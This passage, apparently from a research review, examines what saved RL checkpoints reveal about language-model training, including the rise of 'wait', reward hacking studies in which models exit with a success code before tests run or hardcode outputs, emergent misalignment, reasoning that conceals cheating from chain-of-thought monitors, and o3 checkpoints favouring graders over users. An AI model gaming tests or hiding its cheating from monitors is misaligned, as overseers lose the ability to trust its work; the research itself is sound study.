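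General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the exception among the zero-RL runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as high, and most of the uses were real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." When Kou and colleagues sampled again with other seeds, the rate was lower, between 0.14 and 0.18, but still well above their threshold. The word was nearly absent after the same recipe was applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. Kou and colleagues suspect that the 4B base model had already learned to correct itself this way, because Alibaba describes a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text.

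This exception matters for R1-Zero because a habit can be too rare to show up in a test of the base model but common enough for RL to reinforce. Among R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers, a phrase that the base model used in one answer out of 100,000 would have appeared about 50 times, and GRPO would have reinforced it if those answers scored better than the rest of their groups. It is as hard to tell whether RL created a habit or amplified a rare one as it was for abilities in the pass@k debate. Kou and colleagues also point out that a recent report on a trillion-parameter zero-RL model describes self-checking as emergent without reporting how often the base model used "wait".

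In Olmo 3 the public checkpoints go back to pretraining, so the word's arrival can be dated:

| Point in the training of Olmo 3 7B | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| End of mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Base model, after training on long documents | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Final RL-Zero model for mathematics | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word appeared during mid-training, when the developers added thinking traces. Two other base models trained on reasoning data, MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, write it about as often. The older OLMo 2 7B base rarely writes it, and the models made from it never do.

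Two details weaken the link between the word and the skill. At the end of pretraining, the model solved almost no problems, so it may have written few solutions in which "wait" would fit. And a panel of ten annotators judged only 15 of 27 uses from the mid-training checkpoint to be real reflection. The comparison also shows only the training stage at which the model picked up the word, not which examples it came from. Confirming that it came from the thinking traces would require an experiment like the one by Wang and colleagues, who repeated part of mid-training with "okay" replaced.

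### What RL did to the word in Olmo 3

RL-Zero's base model already wrote "wait", and training made the word much more common. The rate was 24% above the base model's at step 200 and 58% above it at step 400. It peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900 and then fell to about 12.7 in the final model. Comparing only the base and final models would show a rise of two and a half times but miss the peak.

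The size of the rise depends heavily on how the researchers sample. At a temperature of 1.0, the final model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the base model stayed at 5.1. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of the final model's answers also hit the length limit, so many were probably stuck in loops, which low temperatures encourage. The rise also varies by task. RL raised the rate from 4.62 to 17.10 on school arithmetic, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME 2024. Kou and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints only under identical settings.

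The use of "wait" also changed. On one problem that the base model, the step-700 checkpoint and the final model all solved at similar length, the word appeared 10, 16 and 36 times, respectively. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"). The final model also used it before values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

RL does not always have this effect. MiMo's zero-RL model showed a smaller rise, from 4.95 to 6.62. In Olmo 3 Think 7B, where RL follows SFT and DPO, the rate rose from 3.9 to 4.5, and in the 32B version it fell slightly. Kou and colleagues' own RL run, which used a different recipe on the same Olmo base, did not increase the word's rate.

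A more frequent "wait" could mean that the model notices more mistakes or that it has acquired a verbal tic. To separate the two, Kou and colleagues tested each checkpoint with planted errors:

1. Take the opening steps of a correct solution.
2. Make a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
3. Have the checkpoint continue both versions.
4. Record whether "wait" appears within the next two sentences.

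The hit rate is the share of faulty openings that "wait" follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones. A standard measure from psychology combines them:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means "wait" is equally likely with and without an error.

| Olmo 3 7B | After an error | After correct steps | d′ |
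|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| Final RL-Zero model | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

After RL, "wait" was a better sign of an error, although it also followed correct steps more often. Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the link to errors would weaken. But "wait" still isn't proof of a mistake. If one opening in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the final model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier for a model to notice than its own.

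Counting a word does not measure reconsideration itself, so many studies ask a language model to label the sentences that revise earlier work. Kou and colleagues checked this shortcut on 60 sentences, which the panel labelled without knowing which checkpoint had written them. The percentages are estimates, from the weighted sample, of the share of all sentences that revise something:

| Labels from | Base model | Late RL-Zero checkpoint |
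|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

The Qwen judge's labels showed the opposite trend from the panel's, because the judge marked revisions in the base model's text that the panel did not. The judge agreed moderately to well with the panel on individual sentences, so a routine check would probably not have exposed the problem. A study that relied on the judge would have reported that RL halved the amount of reconsideration. The human figures are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0% for the later checkpoint.

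RL rarely seems to teach a model to write "wait", but it can make a model that already writes the word use it more often. In Olmo's case, RL probably also made the model revise its work more. R1-Zero fits this pattern, since its base model already wrote such phrases, but only DeepSeek-AI has the checkpoints to confirm it.

### Reward hacking as it develops

Within-run checkpoints are especially useful for studying reward hacking, because it is hard to tell from a finished model when the hacking began or what else changed with it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own RL environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations, but outsiders could not examine those models. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking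 in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), and released many of the checkpoints.

The researchers trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One let a program stop with a "success" code before the tests ran. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them, such as fake news articles and blog posts. The Olmo models learned to cheat in both setups, but the gpt-oss models did so only when the prompt described the loopholes.

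Misalignment was much less consistent. In two runs with the synthetic documents, Olmo 7B gave misaligned responses 65% and 39% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but 4% and 10% on another called Monitor Disruption. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the RL with the loopholes closed, Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned, so cheating can't account for all of the change. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, the synthetic documents had raised the average misalignment score before RL started. Without these two comparisons, the RL checkpoints would have made reward hacking look more harmful than it was.

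The training curves also showed a change in the models' reasoning. With a KL penalty, Olmo models still cheated, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, their reasoning tended to mention the cheat. This difference matters to anyone who monitors reasoning to catch cheating, but the evidence comes from a few pairs of runs, and Golechha and colleagues say they would need more seeds to claim it.

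Other researchers have already used these checkpoints. One reader of the post had a model answer with all of its reasoning removed, and it cheated in 20 out of 20 samples, so at least in that checkpoint, the cheating did not depend on the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested how often a monitor that reads the reasoning detects a hidden influence on the answer. For an Olmo model, detection fell from 75% before RL to 25% at step 1,200, while for gpt-oss it stayed between 88% and 94%. The paper calls these results illustrative because they come from few checkpoints and small samples.

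Two further studies measured something besides the reward that the model was training on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked a "true reward" for honest solutions during RL, which separates runs that learn to cheat from runs that don't. The cheating carried over to other programming tests, though less to harder ones. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) identified activation directions for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, in the base model, a model after ordinary RL and a model that had learned to cheat. Each concept's direction was almost identical in all three models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Researchers can therefore find such a direction once, in the base model, and use it to follow the whole run, at least for these concepts and this kind of training.

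In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report on 325 runs, the largest record of reward hacking during RL. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. The runs produced 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 hours on A100 chips. For every step, they recorded the rollouts, the rewards and whether each rollout cheated. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

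In these runs, a model that cheated more before RL sometimes took much longer to reach this point than one that cheated less. Onset also depended heavily on the training recipe. It came earlier when the model wrote more answers to each question, which gives a rare cheat more chances to appear and earn a reward. It also came earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, perhaps because honest solutions to the hard problems were too rare to compete with cheating.

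Deng and colleagues used the records to build a simulator that predicts the onset without running the RL. For each training problem it keeps a set of probabilities, S, that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. It draws a batch of imaginary rollouts, B, from these probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The factor α strengthens or weakens the model's existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, including some that spread from one problem to another. The researchers fitted both to ten runs of the 0.6B model and then predicted the outcomes of eight new recipes for the 4B model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Fitting α and β requires rollout outcomes from every step, so a handful of checkpoints would not have been enough.

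### What saved checkpoints miss

A checkpoint contains the model's state at one training step but not the reasons for that state. Even a long series of checkpoints lacks several kinds of information.

Changes in the training settings can also cause sudden differences between checkpoints, and R1-Zero is the clearest case. DeepSeek-AI cut off answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this change made both the model's performance and the length of its answers jump at that step. An answer that hits the limit before giving a result can't earn the reward for accuracy, so the old limit discouraged very long reasoning more than the new one did. The spikes in "wait" after step 8,000 come at about the same time, so the "aha moment" may be partly an effect of the longer limit. Elsewhere the paper attributes R1-Zero's growing thinking time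 solely to the model's own adaptation, which may be fair for the steady growth before step 8,200 but not for the jump. A researcher who had checkpoints from before and after the jump but no list of settings could easily have mistaken it for a sudden discovery by the model.

Checkpoints also don't show what happens between them. In Olmo 3 RL-Zero, 88.9% of the "waits" were originally written "Wait," with a comma, but only 37.5% were in the final model, which often wrote "Wait no" or "Wait let me" instead. Kou and colleagues place the change between steps 1,000 and 1,900. They tested only one checkpoint in that interval, so the comma could have disappeared over a few dozen steps or over several hundred, and the cause can't be read from the weights. A program that searched only for "Wait," would find about 4.4 uses per 1,000 tokens in the base model and 4.7 in the final one, and would miss almost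 the entire rise in the use of "wait".

A model can lose a behaviour and regain it within one run. Golechha and colleagues saw several long runs in which the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. They don't yet have an explanation. The model would be cheating both at a checkpoint shortly before the collapse and at one after it had relearned to cheat, so someone who compared only those two would miss the collapse.

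A third gap is the lack of rollouts and their rewards. In the SimHack environments, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the faulty check. An honest solution and a successful cheat therefore scored the same, and a rising reward curve could mean more of either. Rollouts also show where a behaviour started. In one of the two environments, the model saw a few example tests in the prompt and could pass by satisfying those alone. Early on, most of the programs that did so were wrong, and few had the expected outputs written into them, but programs of the latter kind later took over. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank the training problems by how strongly cheating on each one spread to the others. In the top-ranked problem, which nobody could identify from the weights, a rollout returned the right number for three particular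 inputs and zero for everything else.

Developers also stop or discard runs, and the released checkpoints come from the ones they kept. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* includes curves of the reward hacking that led DeepSeek-AI to limit preference rewards to the end of R1's training. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's reasoning, as measured by Codeforces programming problems, got worse. Even a complete set of checkpoints from the final run might not show this, because DeepSeek-AI chose the schedule to avoid it. Researchers who studied only that run would underestimate how readily this kind of reward leads to hacking.

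Researchers can also select which checkpoints to test within a run. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint of one run for misalignment. For each of the other runs, they chose a checkpoint by hand, just after reward hacking had peaked. This is a sensible way to look for an effect of hacking, but the resulting misalignment rates do not describe a typical point in training.

Finally, a single series of checkpoints can't show how much results vary by chance between training runs. The two Olmo 7B runs that scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague used the same recipe with different seeds. In another pair, where the model had both the synthetic documents and the hints in its prompt, the scores were 44% and 71%. The two runs in each pair, taken separately, could have supported quite different conclusions. The confidence intervals in *Inherited, Not Invented* don't cover this uncertainty, as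 Kou and colleagues acknowledge, because each public series comes from a single training run.

SimHack gives an idea of how many runs a reliable estimate takes. Deng and colleagues trained ten models with each of eight recipes, then repeatedly used five of a recipe's runs to predict the median onset in the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, about twice the simulator's error. This comparison slightly exaggerates the real runs' disadvantage, because chance affects both groups of five, whereas the median of 100 simulated runs hardly varies. Still, a researcher with checkpoints from a single run has far less evidence than five runs provide.

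### Which gaps the open releases fill

Researchers can sometimes settle a question from published logs, without any checkpoints, if there is a comparison run. DeepSeek-AI applied RL to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without the reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Adding it kept language consistency stable, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. These two runs are better evidence that RL can increase language mixing than any of the comparisons between finished models, though they come from one small distilled model.

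For most other questions, researchers depend on what the developers chose to keep:

| Missing from checkpoints | What would supply it | Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Golechha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in settings | Code, configuration files, logs | Code and training scripts | Configuration files, but not the training code | Described in the paper |
| Events between saves | Measurements at every step | Logs, with some doubt about the 3.1 models | Published curves | Published curves |
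| Rollouts and rewards | Saved rollouts with scores | Not listed | Some rollouts | No |
| Discarded runs | Records of trial runs | Not listed | Results from many settings | One pair of curves |
| Variation between seeds | Repeated runs | One run per model | Two seeds for some models | No |

Olmo 3 does best on the first two rows. A researcher who finds a sudden change can use the logs and code from Ettinger and colleagues to check whether a setting changed at the same time. The documentation is less complete for the later 3.1 versions. The model cards for Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* and *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Code* both describe the logs as "coming soon". The mathematics model's card also lists the mathematics data as the training set in one place and the code data in another, probably because of a copying error. For the original mathematics model, Kou and colleagues could determine only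 that the developers had saved the final checkpoint after step 1,900, so they couldn't say how quickly the use of "wait" fell after its peak.

Researchers can replace some of the missing rollouts by loading a checkpoint, sampling new answers to the published RL prompts and scoring them with the published reward code. This gives an estimate of the average reward at that step, or of the share of answers that cheat. Sampling 512 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 19 GPU-hours at the speed of the 32B Olmo run and cost less than $40. However, the new answers are not the ones that changed the weights. If a behaviour spread from a few lucky rollouts early in the run, as a rare cheat can, resampling is unlikely to reproduce them.

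There is no such substitute for discarded runs or for runs with other seeds. The SimHack records would provide both for two small models, with every rollout labelled. Deng and colleagues plan to publish these records but had not done so by October 2026.

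## New training runs as a test of what released models suggest

Released checkpoints show what one training run did. Someone who runs the training can also change the reward, the starting model or the seed and see whether the outcome changes. Most researchers who run these experiments use small models, and many start from released checkpoints.

### A different recipe from the same base model

In the Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints, "wait" becomes more common as RL proceeds. Kou and colleagues checked whether this happens with any RL recipe. They trained the same 7B base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and sampled from both runs under identical settings. By step 400, the released model used "wait" 1.58 times as often as the base model. Their model used it 0.81 times as often as the base model, or 0.93 times counting only answers that finished within the length limit. The gap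 between the two runs was already clear at step 200.

The lack of a KL penalty in Kou and colleagues' training can't explain the difference, because Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of the released run too. A repeat with a small KL penalty gave no clear result. The cause must be another difference between the recipes or chance, which is possible because the released checkpoints come from a single run.

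Kou and colleagues also trained a model to use "Wait" when it had not done so before, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. They then applied their GRPO recipe for 400 steps. The word no longer appeared in 3.07 million tokens, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Answer length could have been the reason. After fine-tuning, 48.4% of the model's answers hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. RL therefore favoured shorter answers, which fell from 2,466 tokens on average to 767, and the model might have dropped "wait" only because it makes answers longer. To check, Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer planted examples, after which only 18.5% of answers hit the limit, and again with a much higher limit:

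| Planted examples | Token limit | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,072 | 7.52 | 0 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 1.60 | Under 0.001 |
| 512 | 8,192 (finished answers only) | 7.45 | Under 0.01 |

The word "wait" disappeared each time, so the token limit was not the main cause. But RL may not have suppressed "wait" specifically. When Kou and colleagues planted "Next," in the same way, RL removed 88% of that too. A habit learned from 512 examples may be too weak to survive RL. In other models whose developers had fine-tuned them on reasoning texts, RL made "wait" more common. Its frequency rose from 1.56 to 2.58 per 1,000 tokens in a Phi-4 model and from 2.79 to 3.21 in Light-R1.

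The new runs show that whether RL multiplies a model's use of "wait" depends on the recipe and the starting model. A researcher with only the released Olmo checkpoints could have concluded that it does so in any model that already uses the word.

### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested whether models that improve during RL are learning from the reward. They gave out rewards at random, whether or not the answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

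The Qwen result is puzzling because random rewards should cancel out. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the advantage A averages zero for every answer, and so does the update before clipping:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

A single run will still drift, just as 500 coin tosses rarely give exactly 250 heads, but the drift should have no preferred direction.

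Shao and colleagues suspect that GRPO's clip causes random rewards to strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the model gives a token a probability of 90%. An increase can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%, but a decrease reaches the lower limit at 72%. The clip therefore limits only decreases for likely tokens. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may help it with mathematics.

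*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

A third explanation is contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math can complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination in its own experiments, on the grounds that its training questions do not come from any source that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could have seen the test questions even if it never saw the training questions.

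In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by generating new school-style arithmetic questions. They ran 500 steps of RL from each of several successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using correct rewards in some runs and random rewards in others. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind of reward raised the average score by more than half a point. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, and correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

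Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and "autodidactic", or self-taught. The last label is too strong, because four of the eight random-reward runs at that checkpoint reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four ended, on average, close to where they began or lower. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

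The checkpoints' scores before RL poorly predicted how much RL could improve them. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

A further experiment tested whether stronger models benefit only because they write better answers. Mao and colleagues took the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one, had each write a fixed set of answers, and attached random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each:

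| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from each set. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by luck can't explain the difference.

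Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the rewards were also random, a later mid-training checkpoint improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems, as long as the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, it never scored above 23%.

The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and choosing that run requires the correct answers, which training with random rewards is meant to avoid using. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct, but their proof does not cover runs selected by test score, so the average gains are better evidence. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have learned something superficial, such as a more reliable way of writing out an answer. The two-token opening that Wang and colleagues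 found for Olmo 3 shows that a superficial change can have a large effect.

A training run with random rewards is a useful control for studies of released zero-RL models. If it produces most of the released model's gain over its base, that gain is weak evidence that the released model learned from having its answers checked. Researchers can't get this control by comparing the released model with its base, and developers rarely publish one.

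### Controlling what the model learns before RL

Even researchers who run RL themselves usually start from a model someone else pretrained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each one was trained on. They generated arithmetic problems as networks of interdependent quantities, then turned each network into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They controlled difficulty through the number of operations. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning steps were also correct, which largely removes the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on AIME.

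Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. The effect on pass@128 depended on both the test and the RL data:

| Operations in the test problems | Base model, with 128 attempts | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | None, whatever the RL data |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Higher after RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations |
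| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Higher after RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

The last row is some of the clearest evidence that RL can extend what a model is able to solve, because the models improved on problems harder than any in their pretraining or RL data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. They argue that Yue and colleagues saw no such gain because pretraining had already covered the mathematics and code in their tests.

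That explanation may not be enough for real models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the Qwen3-8B base model solved 68.3% of AIME problems within 256 attempts, and the RL model solved slightly fewer, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. The training problems may have been too easy or too hard for that model, but nobody can sort real competition problems by difficulty as neatly as these synthetic ones.

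The same researchers also varied how often pretraining included a second kind of story, always in its simplest form. When these stories made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to them. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of pretraining data can therefore determine whether RL works, and outsiders can't check for it in most open-weight models. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

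*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) used more realistic data, pretraining a 1B model on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and other material prepared for OLMo 2. It took checkpoints from various points in pretraining and trained copies of them with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL, using the same questions. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on school arithmetic from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the first-attempt accuracy of SFT followed by RL. On the harder MATH benchmark, RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT.

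RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when the model had not been through SFT, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. A researcher who looked only at the last stage of a model such as Olmo 3 Think, where RL follows SFT and DPO, could therefore mistake the drop in pass@32 for a general effect of RL. The rise in pass@32 without SFT does not prove that RL added anything SFT would not have, because both routes reached similar pass@32 scores on school arithmetic.

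The results of some early runs also depended heavily on the seed. At 4 billion tokens, two runs had nearly identical training rewards, but one improved on the test while the other barely improved at k = 1 and got worse at k = 32, a difference that even complete reward logs would not have revealed. The researchers ran four seeds for these early checkpoints and reported the best, so the rise from 2% to 18% shows what RL can achieve that early but may not be typical.

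In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) kept the base model fixed and varied the SFT data. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play chess, where an engine can score every move. One version learned from positions paired with the best move. Another learned from the best sequence of four to six moves, counting each player's moves separately, followed by an estimate of how much the position would improve. After RL, the two played about equally well, but the first often wrote reasoning inconsistent with the move it chose, while the second's reasoning matched its moves.

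The second model shows that RL does not produce inconsistent reasoning after every kind of SFT. Someone who had only the first finished model might blame RL for it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found that several measurements taken before RL, including how often the model hallucinated, predicted how well it would play afterwards. This makes the SFT checkpoint valuable for a developer to release.

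### Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI did not release R1-Zero's training data or code, so other groups built their own versions. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project began by reproducing the distilled models, which are trained without RL. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B and released the results.

These projects reproduced the large rise in accuracy from RL alone, but not R1-Zero's best scores. The developers of DAPO-Qwen-32B reported 50% on AIME 2024 (the Qwen Pilot Team measured 44.8%), compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. The projects also failed to reproduce the "aha moment", at least in its original wording. Both projects' models almost never write "wait", and in the zero-RL runs that lacked the word, Kou and colleagues found no rise in alternatives such as "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check".

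The difference in base models could explain both failures. DeepSeek-V3-Base has about 21 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, and it already wrote such phrases before RL, whereas Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B. The reproductions therefore show that RL can make a model much more accurate without teaching it to write such phrases, but they don't show that DeepSeek-AI described its run incorrectly. Finding out what RL did to R1-Zero's reasoning would require repeating the run on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which would cost about $200,000 if everything worked the first time.

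### Studies of a laboratory's own runs

Researchers also want to know about models that no outsider could afford to train. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether RL had taught OpenAI's o3 to please whatever grades its answers, even when users or developers want something else. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt could have alerted the model to the test. They used training to change what the model believed instead:

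1. Write synthetic documents in which two parties have different preferences. For example, users prefer one way of writing repeated steps in a program, and the grader prefers another.
2. Fine-tune the model on these documents.
3. Give the model tasks without mentioning either preference, and record which one it follows.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to hack rewards, and found that these models had become much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. They then tested checkpoints from a single o3 run that had no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that these checkpoints often followed the grader over users or developers, and that later checkpoints did so more on some coding and alignment tasks. Without a comparison run, the researchers can't separate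 the effects of RL in general from those of this run's tasks and rewards.

The study needed checkpoints from the o3 run and permission to fine-tune them. The method does not need the original rollouts or reward code, so anyone could apply it to the Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints, or to those that Golechha and colleagues released from their reward-hacking runs. That would be a good test of whether the trend appears in other models. It could not confirm the result for o3, whose weights remain private, or show what happens when RL covers as many tasks as a leading lab uses.

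Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) is more theoretical. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more or less common during RL.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a model that gives each answer a probability π before an update and π′ after it, the equation can take this form:

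$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[s'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\pi'}{\pi},\, s\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[s'-s]$$

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and s′ is the same measurement after the update. When the trait is in the text itself, s′ equals s and the last term is zero. The two can differ when s measures the model's internal activity.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers contain a joke. Half of those are correct, compared with a quarter of the others, so 30% of all answers are correct. If an update doubles the probability of every correct answer and lowers that of every wrong one by the same factor, jokes rise to 25.7% of answers. They have "hitchhiked" on correctness, since the reward doesn't depend on them. The researchers first showed this effect in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits associated with better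 actions spread, while those associated with worse ones declined. They then tested the equation on small language models.

To measure this kind of selection, researchers need sample answers, their rewards, and the model from before and after an update. They can get these from a small run of their own. Two released checkpoints are a partial substitute, because researchers can sample answers from the earlier one and calculate each answer's probability under both. This works only when the checkpoints are close together. If RL made every token in a 10,000-token answer 0.1% more probable, the whole answer would become about 22,000 times as probable, and a few such answers would dominate the estimate. Researchers need a laboratory's own run only to find out which traits are spreading in that laboratory's models.

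Since November 2026, a few outsiders have had another way to study such runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get model checkpoints, source code and training data. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Such a team can examine evidence that open checkpoints don't provide. But OpenAI selects the checkpoints for Apollo's first stage and may ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports. Nobody outside the arrangement can repeat the tests.

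### How well small runs predict large ones

Some findings have held up across a range of model sizes. Zero-RL almost never introduced the word "wait" in models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. The SimHack simulator, fitted to a 0.6B model, predicted fairly well when a 4B model would start to hack its rewards. Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards became effective before random ones in both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The Price equation holds at any size because it is a mathematical identity, although the traits that spread can differ.

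Other results changed with the model. The General-Reasoner recipe taught a 4B Qwen3 model, but not the 14B version, to write "wait". In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never reached the stage at which random rewards help. The 1B model in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* gained 5 to 10 points on MATH from RL alone, while R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024. The tests and data differ too much to calculate how the gain changes with model size, but nobody could have predicted R1-Zero's rise from a small run like this.

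Model size can affect reward hacking because, as *Checking the Checkers* points out, a model can't exploit a loophole it never finds. A weak model may therefore look safer than a strong one trained with the same reward. Size is not the only factor, since the same review reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Small runs also tend to use one kind of task, and some behaviours may emerge only when tasks are varied. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which an AI can earn rewards either through habits that suit particular tasks or by reasoning about what will be rewarded. Reasoning about reward works on every task, so more varied training favours it. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to prevail over the habits. If the toy model is right, a small run on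 arithmetic might produce no reward-seeking even if a large run on thousands of tasks would. The growing tendency in the o3 checkpoints is consistent with this, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the range of tasks, so other explanations also fit.

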